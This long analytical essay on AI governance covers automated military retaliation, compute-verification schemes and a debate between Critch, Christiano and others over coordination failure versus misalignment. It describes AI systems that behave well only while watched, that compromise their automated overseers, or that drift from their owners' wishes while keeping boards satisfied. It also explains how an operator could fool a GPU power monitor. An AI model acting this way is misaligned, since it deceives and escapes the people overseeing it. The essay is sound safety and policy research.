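It is very hard to tell whether a state has delegated military decisions for defence or for attack. A program that orders retaliation within seconds could also order a first strike. A rival can count launchers by satellite, but it can't see whether an officer or a program decides when to fire, and a software update could change that overnight. (How far anyone could verify a limit on delegation is a separate problem.) Military delegation therefore belongs in the top row of Jervis's table, but we still have to determine which column it belongs in.

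How much a state gains by acting faster than its rival probably depends on the weapons. In cyber operations or a fight between drones, the faster side may disable the other before it can respond, so speed favours the attacker. A state with well-hidden submarines has less need to hurry, because it can still retaliate the day after an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that the more confident a country is that its nuclear forces could retaliate, the less likely it should be to take dangerous risks with AI in those forces.

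AI might destroy that confidence, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe fear, but a first strike would still be a terrible gamble. The podcast episode *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* argues that leaders would have to fire hundreds of nuclear weapons, relying on abilities they couldn't test in advance and certain they would succeed. Suppose the enemy has 300 weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is about 5%. If the chance for each weapon is 99.9%, the chance of destroying them all rises to 74%, which still leaves about a one-in-four chance of nuclear retaliation.

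This weakens the Lawfare example, but it still holds because a frightened leader may act on a false belief. Jervis's own example was 1914, when governments thought that attackers had the advantage and four years of trench warfare showed otherwise. In Axios' *Avoiding the AI weapons race*, Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons, similarly warns that treating AI as an arms race creates a self-fulfilling prophecy.

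### What Dafoe added in 2020

A year after the Lawfare article, Dafoe wrote an essay on AI governance that gives more reasons why states might fail to agree. One is that new technology can shift power between them. Suppose two states, A and B, are dividing something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Today each would win with probability 50%, so each can expect 40 from a war. Suppose also that AI will soon raise A's chance of winning to 80%. A could then expect 70 from a war and would accept no less in a settlement, so B would get at most 30. B therefore does better by fighting now, for an expected 40, than by waiting.

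A and B would both prefer a deal in which B gets 45 and A keeps 55, but A can't show that it will honour the deal once it is stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It can lead to war even if both leaders understand their situation perfectly, so better information or honest AI advisers wouldn't solve it. That makes it one of the best arguments for pessimism about states in these texts, though it is absent from the Lawfare article and Critch's stories.

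Dafoe also argued that competition can destroy more than safety. Rivals cut corners on safety when it conflicts with performance, and he expected them to do the same to any other human value that gets in the way of winning, suggesting privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies as examples. One reader objected that competition often improves safety, because customers pay for it, as with cars and products for babies. The reader added that when firms neglect safety, it is often because customers don't much want it. Another comment noted that only 2% of Ford's customers once paid $27 extra for seat belts. On this view, competition makes AI less safe than people want only because the harm falls on outsiders who have no say in the purchase.

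Dafoe agreed that harm to outsiders makes a race much worse, but he said a race can happen without it. He was concerned with the safety of the developer, and perhaps of the world, rather than of the customer. A competitor may knowingly accept more risk to itself in order to keep up. Even without an explosion or a rogue machine, it harms its rival, because whatever raises one side's chance of winning lowers the other's. Each side ignores the loss it causes the other, so together they put more into winning than is good for them.

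He defined competitive pressure as the amount by which a little more effort raises the chance of winning. Pressure is low if the outcome is mostly luck, or if one side is so far ahead that effort hardly matters, and it can be very high in a close race. A standard formula for contests shows the effect. Let *x* and *y* be what two rivals sacrifice, in money or in safety, and let the first one win with probability

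*x*^*r* / (*x*^*r* + *y*^*r*),

where *r* measures how strongly effort decides the result. If neither can gain by changing its effort alone, each sacrifices *r*/4 of the value of the prize. With a prize worth 10, that is 0.5 when *r* is 0.2, 2.5 when *r* is 1, and 5 when *r* is 2. Each rival wins half the time whatever *r* is, so its expected winnings are always 5. In the last case, the race has consumed everything that it offered.

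States in a close race would therefore gain the most from an agreement but also be the most tempted to break it. Dafoe did not conclude from this that they will fail. He thought that any detailed plan for international control of AI written many years ahead was almost guaranteed to fail, but that the attempt would leave behind people who understood the problem. His example was the effort to put atomic weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. Its most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, depended on the brilliance of a few people such as Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves nearly stopped it, and in Dafoe's judgement Bernard Baruch then distorted it and argued for it badly. The effort failed, but these problems make it hard to say what competent diplomacy could have achieved.

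### The Flash War

Critch's Flash War, in which two countries automate all-out retaliation and a malfunction sets it off, is a nearly pure example of the security dilemma. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the story ends the same way even with humans in the loop. The people who watch the system's output have public instructions to retaliate if it reports an attack, and their involvement would help only if they were allowed to doubt the report.

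Why would a state do this? A threat deters better if the enemy believes that nobody will lose their nerve. Suppose each state faces a yearly risk of 0.5% that its rival will deliberately attack and destroy it. Automatic retaliation removes that risk, but it adds a 0.3% risk of a malfunction that destroys both. These invented numbers give the following yearly risks, with A's first:

| | B keeps people in charge | B automates |
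|---|---|---|
| A keeps people in charge | 0.5%, 0.5% | 0.8%, 0.3% |
| A automates | 0.3%, 0.8% | 0.6%, 0.6% |

Each state lowers its own risk by automating, whatever the other does, but when both automate, each faces a 0.6% annual risk of destruction instead of 0.5%. Over fifty years, 0.6% a year amounts to about a 26% chance of destruction. More generally, if *a* is the risk of deliberate attack and *m* the risk of a malfunction, a state wants to automate when *a* is greater than *m*, but both are worse off for automating when *a* is less than 2*m*. Both conditions hold when *a* is between *m* and 2*m*. If hidden submarines reduce *a* to 0.2%, neither state has a reason to automate.

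Making the machines partly safer can make delegation more dangerous unless the states also agree not to delegate. Suppose *a* is still 0.2%, and a hotline or better sensors halve the malfunction risk to 0.15%. Automation is now attractive to each state, so both adopt it and face a combined risk of 0.3%, which is worse than before.

Critch recognises that better detection would make the war less likely, but he considers the use of threats to deter threats an equally essential cause. He links this to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural risk and says the two countries' relationship is marked by great distrust and an "absence of de-escalation solutions". The story depends most on that absence, which Critch assumes without argument. The countries have no hotline and no delay before firing, and nobody on either side can call off the response. Critch knows that this premise can vary, since he adds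 that a slow war would give peacemakers more chances to step in.

People were already proposing such measures. In January 2021, two months before Critch's post, the think tank CNAS (2021) recommended that states consider confidence-building measures for military AI, which use transparency, notification and monitoring to prevent accidental conflict. It also thought armed forces were adopting AI fairly routinely, much as they had adopted computers, and were not in a fervent arms race. States could ignore the recommendation, but a story in which no one has tried such measures shows what happens without them and is not evidence that states won't try them.

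### Would leaders hand over so much?

Shulman doubted that leaders would delegate so completely to systems that forecast so badly. He accepted that failed bargaining could still end in mutual destruction, but thought this shouldn't come as a surprise on average, because the AI should be warning of it with calibrated forecasts. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten.

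The commenter who had proposed the misjudging military AI replied that leaders might keep the power to take back control and still not use it. Once a war had started, events might move too fast, and a leader might expect that intervening would lose the war. The commenter pointed out that leaders have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. If leaders could judge their systems accurately, that might be because researchers had built simulations to test how the systems handle conflict. On this view, Shulman's optimism depends partly on the AI cooperation research he doubted was needed.

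Forecasts of accidental war would be difficult to check because such wars are so rare. If the true risk is 1% a year and the system puts it at 0.01%, ten quiet years are still 90% likely, so leaders would learn almost nothing from them. An article on the security site War on the Rocks raises the concern that if nuclear launch were automated, people would tend to trust the machine too much, and would understand a machine learning system less well than the fixed rules of Dead Hand, the Soviet system for retaliating if the leadership was destroyed. Someone might also hack an automated launch system to start a war between two enemies.

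Shulman's argument is stronger on how complete the delegation has to be. The Flash War requires two governments to give up their last chance to veto the decision that matters most to their survival. Competition might lead them to delegate a great deal and still keep that veto.

### A few large powers

Shulman's broader reason for optimism is that few governments would have to agree. Writing in 2021, he put the American economy at over $20 trillion, the United States with its NATO allies and Japan at over $40 trillion, China at over $14 trillion and the world at over $130 trillion. He added that AI and computing were even more concentrated. His figures give these countries about 42% of the world economy, but his world total appears to be adjusted for differences in local prices, while his figure for China is at market exchange rates. At market rates, the world economy was then about $85 trillion,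 which makes their share roughly 64%.

A few governments with authority over the leading companies could therefore force a slowdown. They are few enough to bargain and rich enough to bear a heavy cost while staying ahead of everyone else. Shulman also took encouragement from their record of regulating companies and avoiding nuclear war. He thought this might change if AI let small countries with looser rules, or small firms operating there, match the superpowers before anyone could stop them.

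But concentration solves only some of the difficulties. Two powers can negotiate more easily than two hundred, but by Dafoe's definition, two powers in a close race are under the greatest competitive pressure. The Flash War involves only two countries. Shulman's argument works best if leaders see the danger they share as larger than the danger from each other, and it doesn't address the commitment problem. When Critch asked him how confident he was that American and Chinese cultures wouldn't race to the bottom in giving up human control, Shulman gave no percentage.

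### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The two governments Shulman had in mind have since begun to talk. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, and both sides announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which promised another exchange in or before November. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese announcement used the term AI.

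It was a small step. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. Progress since then has been slow. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that work on the dialogue had begun, but EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) still described the channel as planned. Bessent also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, eight weeks after the announcement, officials had not settled the channel's details, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

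The Shenzhen meeting produced something closer to a limit on delegation. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". This goes further than Xi's November 2024 understanding with Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account was vaguer and did not mention military operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

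Even on Bessent's account, the agreement wouldn't rule out the version of the Flash War in which people watch the screens and have orders to retaliate. It also seems not to cover smaller operations, such as breaking into a rival's networks, where the pressure to move at machine speed is probably greatest. An incident channel would provide some of the de-escalation missing from Critch's story, but only if neither side's weapons respond before someone can call.

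The rivalry continued alongside the talks. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. He insisted that competition had nothing to do with the agreement on human involvement. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed and wouldn't allow any "globalist regulation" of the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* notes that Trump and Xi were meeting for the third time that year and expected to meet again in December.

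All this supports Shulman's view that a few leaders can reach an understanding while they compete, and it counts against assuming that rivals will have no means of de-escalation. It is much weaker evidence on whether they would accept a limit that required sacrifice, since neither has agreed to slow anything down. The two governments may also have little to share through the channel. Lee and Hedlin (2026) point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that AI companies in both countries don't currently give their governments the information it would need. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and the main federal agency that tests AI has a budget of $15 million a year, against nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has wide authority over its companies but divides the supervision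 of AI among several agencies. If an AI system caused a serious incident, either government might learn of it too late to warn the other.

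## Whether limits could be enforced on those who refuse them

Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed on a limit that required both to give something up. Other governments could still refuse it, and firms in both countries could pretend to comply. A holdout, meaning a firm or state that stays outside an agreement and gains from others' restraint, can ruin a limit that everyone else keeps. To prevent that, the parties have to find out who is delegating too much to AI and stop them early, because a violator may become too strong to punish, or its AI too useful to switch off.

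### States that brake

Christiano deals with national restraint in one sentence of *What failure looks like*. Some states may really put on the brakes, he writes, but "they will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". This prediction holds only if few states slow down, if delegation to AI gives the others a large advantage within years, and if no sanctions or shared controls offset that advantage. He doesn't defend any of these assumptions in the post.

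Some invented growth rates show how much depends on them. Suppose that states that brake grow by 3% a year.

| Growth of the other states | Time for a braking state's economy to halve relative to theirs | Time for them to overtake a braking coalition that starts with 60% of the world economy |
|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 3 years | under 2 years |
| 10% a year | 10.5 years | 6 years |
| 5% a year | 36 years | 21 years |

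If delegation produces growth of 30%, even a coalition with a majority of the world economy can't hold out for long against those who refuse limits. But sanctions that cut their growth from 10% to 5% would give the coalition another fifteen years.

Such sanctions are more feasible for AI than for most technologies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them, and three firms make the fast memory they need. A coalition that included those firms' governments could stop a small holdout from getting many new chips, though the holdout would keep the ones it had. The coalition would have much less power over China, which has its own chip industry, and hardly any over the United States. Christiano's claim is therefore weak for states in general,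 but much stronger if one of the two largest powers refuses the limit.

He adds that appearing prosperous is one of the easily measured goals that AI systems pursue in his story. States that keep delegating might therefore look richer than they are, which would exaggerate their economic lead, though a military lead would be harder to fake. Voters in a state that limited delegation would still see their neighbours' economic figures and might demand the same policy.

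The US vice-president, JD Vance, has reasoned as Christiano expects politicians to. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as saying that he didn't know whether he would pause dangerous AI development, because China might not pause too. His doubt is about pausing alone, so a joint limit that each side could check would answer it.

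### Looser rules next door

In version 1c of the Production Web story from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch explains how states might abandon restraint. Some countries loosen their rules to attract the automated companies, and their output, exports and supply of cheap goods boom. Stricter countries either loosen theirs too or "fall behind in significance".

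Moving to escape strict rules works only if a company can still sell in the countries it leaves. Suppose a company earns 80 under strict rules and 100 under loose ones, and the strict countries buy 60% of its output. If they refuse imports from unregulated companies, it would earn only 40 after moving, so it stays. Moving is more profitable only if the strict countries buy less than 20% of its output. The countries in Critch's story never try refusing imports. They would have to do so early, because the automated companies come to trade mainly with one another, and a ban would then affect less of their trade.

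*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) offers evidence of the pressure Critch describes. It reports that lawmakers in both the United States and China appeared to be backing away from more ambitious rules for fear of falling behind the other country. American lobbyists had argued that strict safety rules would give China the lead.

Countries haven't always competed to have the weakest rules on other technologies. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, observes that hardly any country pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of people, although she thinks both could make a country more competitive and no explicit agreement between countries forbids them. When a researcher in China edited the genes of babies, the authorities there imprisoned him. But a country that allowed such research would wait a generation for any economic gain, whereas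 Critch's loosely regulated countries start to boom as soon as the companies arrive. Grace's examples are therefore weaker evidence of how countries would act if weak rules brought economic gains before the next election.

### What makes delegation irreversible

In the proxy story, reform starts to become harder when companies capture their regulators. Later, millions of systems that pursue simple goals resist large-scale attempts at repair. They don't have to intend this. A system that raises a firm's profit by whatever method works may weaken a new rule that would lower that profit. Christiano gives a plausible reason for resistance to grow as automation spreads, but he says only that this happens "eventually", after a period in which people recognise the problems and restrict abuses. He doesn't show that this period is too short to reach an agreement.

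His argument about influence-seeking systems is better because it gives an actual reason to expect enforcement to fail. He calls attempts to suppress such systems "immune systems", and says that these attempts work only while the people or programs doing the suppressing have some advantage in understanding. Once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, the oversight has to be automated too. The same training pressures may then make the overseers influence-seeking, or the systems they watch may outwit and compromise them. The argument would be weaker if people could build overseers by a different method that avoided this defect.

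The revolt comes late because influence-seeking systems behave well until people can no longer recover. Christiano explains people's dependence on these systems separately, by suggesting that reducing society's reliance on fragile machines might be very expensive.

In the Production Web, people depend on the companies for basic needs, so a shutdown in version 1c would mean civil war. The software organisations in the fast version also bribe people, giving homeowners cars and yachts to discourage opposition and feeding much of humanity for free. Worried officials act slowly because the benefits are so obvious.

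It is quite believable that people would defend whatever feeds them, but Critch considers only a complete shutdown after people have become completely dependent on the automated companies. A government could have acted earlier by requiring that food and water supplies keep working without those companies. Critch writes that it doesn't matter how or when governments and banks fall behind, "only that they fall behind eventually". He varies who outpaces the regulators, but someone always does. His story therefore assumes a point of no return. To argue for it, he would have to compare how fast dependence grows with how fast governments can act, which Christiano doesn't do either.

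### One treaty that held and one that didn't

Grace mainly argues that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces pushing them are weaker than many assume. Her examples include nuclear energy, geoengineering and much medical research. The US drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Even without a ban, progress can be slow. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

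She admits that she is guessing about the value of some of her examples. Most of the examples also concern technologies that governments already regulated at home, and few offered an advantage over a military rival. They are good evidence against treating progress as unstoppable, but weaker evidence that a determined state would hold back.

Grace also uses a simple game to question whether AI is an arms race. Each of two players can build AI at a cost of 1. A player who builds alone takes 10 from the other, but if anybody builds, there is a chance *q* of a disaster that costs both players 10 instead. Grace works out the case where *q* is 50%, in which each player does best by copying the other. The same payoffs give the results for any *q*:

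- Building alone is worth 9 − 20*q*, against 0 if neither builds. It pays if *q* is below 45%.
- If the other player builds, building too is worth −1 − 10*q*, against −10 for holding back. It pays if *q* is below 90%.

If a player puts the risk above 90%, no treaty is needed, because building is a mistake whatever the other player does. Between 45% and 90%, a believable promise that the other player will hold back is enough. A player who puts the risk below 45% will build even if everyone else holds back, so only a penalty can stop it. At 20%, for example, the penalty has to be worth more than 5. The player most likely to refuse limits is therefore the one with the lowest estimate of the risk.

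The 1963 ban on nuclear testing lasted even though France and China refused to join. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space. France went on testing above ground until 1974 and China until 1980, but the three original parties kept to the ban, apart from some radioactive leaks from underground tests. Other countries could detect an explosion in the atmosphere without sending inspectors. The parties also gave up little, because they could continue testing underground, where the superpowers had failed to agree on inspections.

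The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory from outside. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected and described the programme in 1989, and Russia's president admitted to it in 1992.

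The United States had given up its biological weapons unilaterally in 1969, before the convention existed. Its main rival sped up its own program, but the United States didn't fall behind militarily in any way that mattered, because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. In his sentence, Christiano assumes that a state has no such substitute for AI.

### Finding hidden computers

An AI agreement would resemble the test ban as long as dangerous systems needed buildings that satellites could see. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: controlling the use of chips at known sites, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous systems come to need less computing power.

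They measure sites in equivalents of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. The four proposals they examined that set a strict limit on a training run put it between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a fairly typical rate, a hidden site would reach those limits in the following times:

| Hidden chips | Limit of 10²⁴ | Limit of 10²⁵ | Limit of 10²⁷ | How visible the site is |
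|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years | fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years | has cooling like that of a hospital or supermarket |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years | mostly detectable by satellite, unless somebody hides it |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months | difficult to conceal |

Inspectors could probably enforce the loosest limit for now, because a violator would need an enormous site or many years. They would have little chance of enforcing the strictest one against someone with a thousand untracked chips. The figure of 10,000 chips for reliable detection comes from one analysis of public information, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better.

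The parties can't choose a loose limit and keep it, because better algorithms reduce the computing power that a given ability requires. If the requirement halved every year, a system that needed 10²⁷ operations today would need about 10²⁴ in ten years. Untracked chips also accumulate. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that on the order of a million might remain unaccounted for after further tracing. The parties would have fewer missing chips to find if they reached an agreement soon than if they waited. This is a better argument for a deadline than any in the stories, though the deadline is for controlling computing power rather than reversing delegation.

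Governments could slow the fall by restricting research into better algorithms, but those restrictions are harder to verify. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of two leading models, which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100 equivalents for about half of the innovations behind them. He calls a cluster of that size effectively undetectable. Testing whether an idea works at full scale takes many more chips, so researchers working in secret would still be at a disadvantage. Scher speculates that criminal penalties might reduce effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

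Inspectors would also need informers. Scher's list of 28 possible measures includes rewards for whistleblowers, and he notes that the US financial regulator has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. The list also includes short-notice inspections on the model of the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members can demand to see any site in another member state. No member has used that right, so nobody knows how a government with something to hide would respond.

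### Checking the computers that inspectors know about

The technical problem looks more manageable at known sites. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check what AI chips are doing. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, and are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, but that the human ones could provide some assurance with little preparation.

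In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of a single chip and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, which meant answering queries or sitting idle. A program then flagged any readings that differed from this pattern. It caught at least 99.9% of five-second stretches of forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. In continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, usually within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

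An operator can defeat this check by tampering with the recordings of permitted work. In Kimpson's test, adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold stopped the monitor from detecting one kind of disguised training. The monitor raised no extra alarms and still recognised undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with undisguised training would have thought it was working. The experiment also used only one chip and a small model, and no operator was adapting to the monitor.

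Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring a data centre's cables instead. Their device would record a digital fingerprint of everything that entered or left, and an auditor could later demand the data behind randomly chosen fingerprints. If an operator misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 such checks would have a 96% chance of exposing it. The device is still a design, although they think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), cryptographic proof that a developer trained a model as declared also needs more research.

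All this work mainly covers how developers build and run AI models, which is only part of what the stories are about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that regulators would ideally ban dangerous AI itself, but people understand the dangers too poorly to define it, so inspectors would look for large training runs as a proxy, which has the weakness Christiano described. Delegation is even harder to detect. A company that hands its management to AI is running a finished model, which Kimpson's monitor classifies as permitted work. The current in a power cable can't show whether a director read the model's advice before approving it. Inspectors could limit the supply of systems capable of running companies, but they would have to look inside the companies to limit what those systems are allowed to decide.

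Finding a violation is useful only if somebody can still respond. Suppose a violator gains 5 by finishing a project undetected, as in Grace's game when the risk is 20%, and loses 5 if caught in time. The penalty deters the violator if the chance of being caught in time is above 50%. Inspectors with a 10% chance of finding the project each month would catch an 18-month project 85% of the time but a four-month project only 34% of the time, so they would deter only the slower project.

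Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how to respond to a violation. They also find that proposals focus more on monitoring known chips than on keeping chips from outsiders. Of the eight proposals they compared, three included export controls on AI chips, and only one would restrict outsiders' access to cloud computing. Without that restriction, a holdout with no chips of its own could rent them from a company inside the agreement.

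### What governments can enforce now

The European Union has the strongest powers over general-purpose AI models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models, order them to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules apply to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, so the EU already uses access to its market to enforce its rules abroad, which Critch's strict countries don't do. But the rules mostly require documentation and, for the most capable models, risk assessment and incident reports. Separate EU rules do require human oversight for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, but they apply from a later date.

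US states have gone further than the federal government in regulating AI. A 2025 California law requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, however, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. American companies therefore face some rules, but the federal government, whose support an international limit would need most, has been trying to weaken them.

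For a company with annual sales of $50 billion, the maximum Californian penalty is about ten minutes' revenue and the maximum European fine is about eleven days' revenue. A company that expected to lose more than the fine by obeying a rule would do better to break the rule and pay, unless the Commission also ordered it to withdraw the model. The threat of withdrawal is credible as long as European businesses could manage without the model, and becomes less credible as more of them hand their work over to it.

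## Whether failed agreement or misaligned AI causes the catastrophe

In the comments on Critch's post, people disagreed about where the danger comes from. Christiano, Carl Shulman and the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy thought the Production Web catastrophe could happen only if AI systems failed their owners. They argued that systems that served their owners could also help them cooperate, so nobody would run out of oxygen. Critch thought everyone could die even if each system served its owner fairly well, because the owners hadn't agreed to slow down.

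### What happened to the shareholders

Kosoy objected that the management software and trading organisations in the stories weren't pursuing their users' goals, which would be a problem even if the world contained only one such system. Critch asked whether she had inferred this from the bad ending or could point to a decision by one system that showed it. Christiano admitted that this was hard to answer, because the story describes few individual decisions. But he pointed out that Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes the companies' true objectives as opaque networks of parameters, tuned to produce good business results in the early days of the software. Christiano thought this amounted to saying that the firms are misaligned. Critch would have preferred "imperfectly aligned" but accepted "misaligned".

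Christiano also asked who benefits from what the companies produce. He argued that an aligned company would also automate everything, join the same web of trades and produce as much as it could, so competition can explain why all the companies produce so much but not why their owners end up with nothing. When food and oxygen run short, a company that works for humans should put as much effort into securing oxygen for them as it once put into building factories. Critch answered that by then the machines had gradually become less aligned with human values, and that each board had approved its own part of the decline.

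Critch's position is strongest for resources that nobody owns. Suppose a thousand equal companies are using up the oxygen, and all their shareholders would pay a great deal to keep it. A company that stops alone spares its shareholders only a thousandth of the harm and loses all its business. Software that served those shareholders perfectly might advise carrying on, although it would also advise them to seek a deal. Kosoy accepted a similar possibility, that systems aligned with different users might interact in a way that left everybody worse off, and Critch said this was what he meant. The loss of farmland and drinking water is harder for him to explain, because an aligned company could buy some and reserve it for its owners.

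Another commenter doubted that companies act in their shareholders' interests even now. A company tries to raise its share price, which can conflict with what is good for the people who hold the shares. Critch similarly thought that humanity was on a slippery slope, and mentioned the many people who feel used by their employers. Christiano replied that this shows the economy serves some people better than others, which is a serious complaint but a different one, since Critch's argument required firms to fail their own owners.

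In one version of Critch's argument, a subculture comes to favour efficiency over human values. Its technology is aligned with its members, but the members themselves don't care enough about humanity's survival, so solving intent alignment wouldn't help. The catastrophe then depends on these people outcompeting everyone else, which Critch never fully explained, and on their continuing until they lose control of their own survival too. He suggested that they might do so wilfully, carelessly or through a mixture of both.

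### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch thought that Christiano was treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. He preferred to treat it as a quantity, or as a process of increasing that quantity, and he warned against rounding a number very close to 1 up to 1. If you multiply 1 by itself a million times you still have 1, but with 0.9999 almost nothing is left:

0.9999^1,000,000 = e^(1,000,000 × ln 0.9999) ≈ e^(−100) ≈ 4 × 10^−44

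Critch didn't specify what the million things were. If 0.9999 is the probability that a system gets one decision right, and errors are independent, the result is the probability that it gets a million decisions right in a row. On average it would get 100 wrong. If the errors all came from a single flaw that the system either had or didn't have, the chance of a million right decisions would still be 99.99%.

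The figure is also weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe unless one uncorrected error is fatal. If the errors are independent but people catch and reverse 99.9% of them, an average of 0.1 errors goes uncorrected, and the chance that none does is about 90%.

The arithmetic suits Critch's story better as a model of drift. Suppose that each decision preserves 99.99% of the remaining match between what the system does and what the board wants. About 90% of the match is left after 1,000 decisions, and about 37% after 10,000. The match never falls below 90% if the board meets every 1,000 decisions and fully restores it, but nothing stops the decline once the board gives up its meetings. This would explain how such a small concession could do so much damage. However, the model assumes that the drift always goes in the same direction and that the system never corrects it.

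Critch anticipated that last objection. He wondered whether Christiano believed that a system that starts out close enough to aligned will tend to become perfectly aligned. Critch doubted that many systems would start out that close, or that anyone could define "close enough" without considering the social setting, including what the other parties were bargaining for.

Christiano accepted that alignment comes in degrees, and said it is even messier than a single number. He objected to calling the automated chief executive only slightly misaligned. It keeps its board happy with each decision while drifting further from what the board wants, which he considered a central example of misalignment. He would expect this behavior if researchers made no progress and companies deployed existing machine learning systems in that role. He compared the system to somebody who takes your belongings and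 returns them only if you check on that person every day, and to somebody who behaves well only when you can check, knowing that their other actions will lead to your death.

Both of them are partly right under Christiano's 2018 definition of alignment, which concerns what a system is trying to do. Early in Critch's account, the system gives up its meetings because the board orders it to, after an honest warning, so it is still trying to do what its owner wants. By the end, the companies are using up the oxygen that their owners breathe, and no instruction from the board explains that. Critch doesn't identify when the first kind of system becomes the second.

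### A catastrophe that needs both failures

Rohin Shah, who summarised Critch's and Christiano's stories for the Alignment Newsletter, thought they described much the same catastrophe, which Critch presented mainly as a failure of coordination and Christiano as a failure of alignment. He thought the stories would no longer seem very plausible if people eliminated either failure or made it much less severe. Critch agreed, in effect conceding that good enough alignment would make his own stories implausible even if companies and governments were no better at reaching agreements.

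Critch offers two explanations of the Production Web's ending: many agents each contributed to it, and competitive pressure gradually excluded people from control. He considers them compatible, just as chemistry and biology can both describe the same human body. The remedy based on the first explanation is to give every agent a strong preference against human extinction, and the remedy based on the second is to reduce the pressure. Critch calls both remedies "complementary, and arguably necessary".

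His critics gave coordination a role as well. Shulman thought competition was the main reason people would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. Kosoy had made a similar point in a September 2020 comment on Clarke's post. She wrote that systems that can plan far ahead in the real world are profitable for whoever deploys them but destroy everything of value in the long term, which she called a tragedy of the commons. On her account, misaligned systems cause the catastrophe, and a failure to coordinate leads people to deploy them.

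Critch's post quotes a short example by Katja Grace in which both failures occur in a single transaction. An AI system with strange values offers a businessman, Bob, a great business in exchange for the future. The deal requires Bob not to care what everyone else loses, and the system's goals to differ from people's. Grace thought this was a natural way for an economy to destroy the future.

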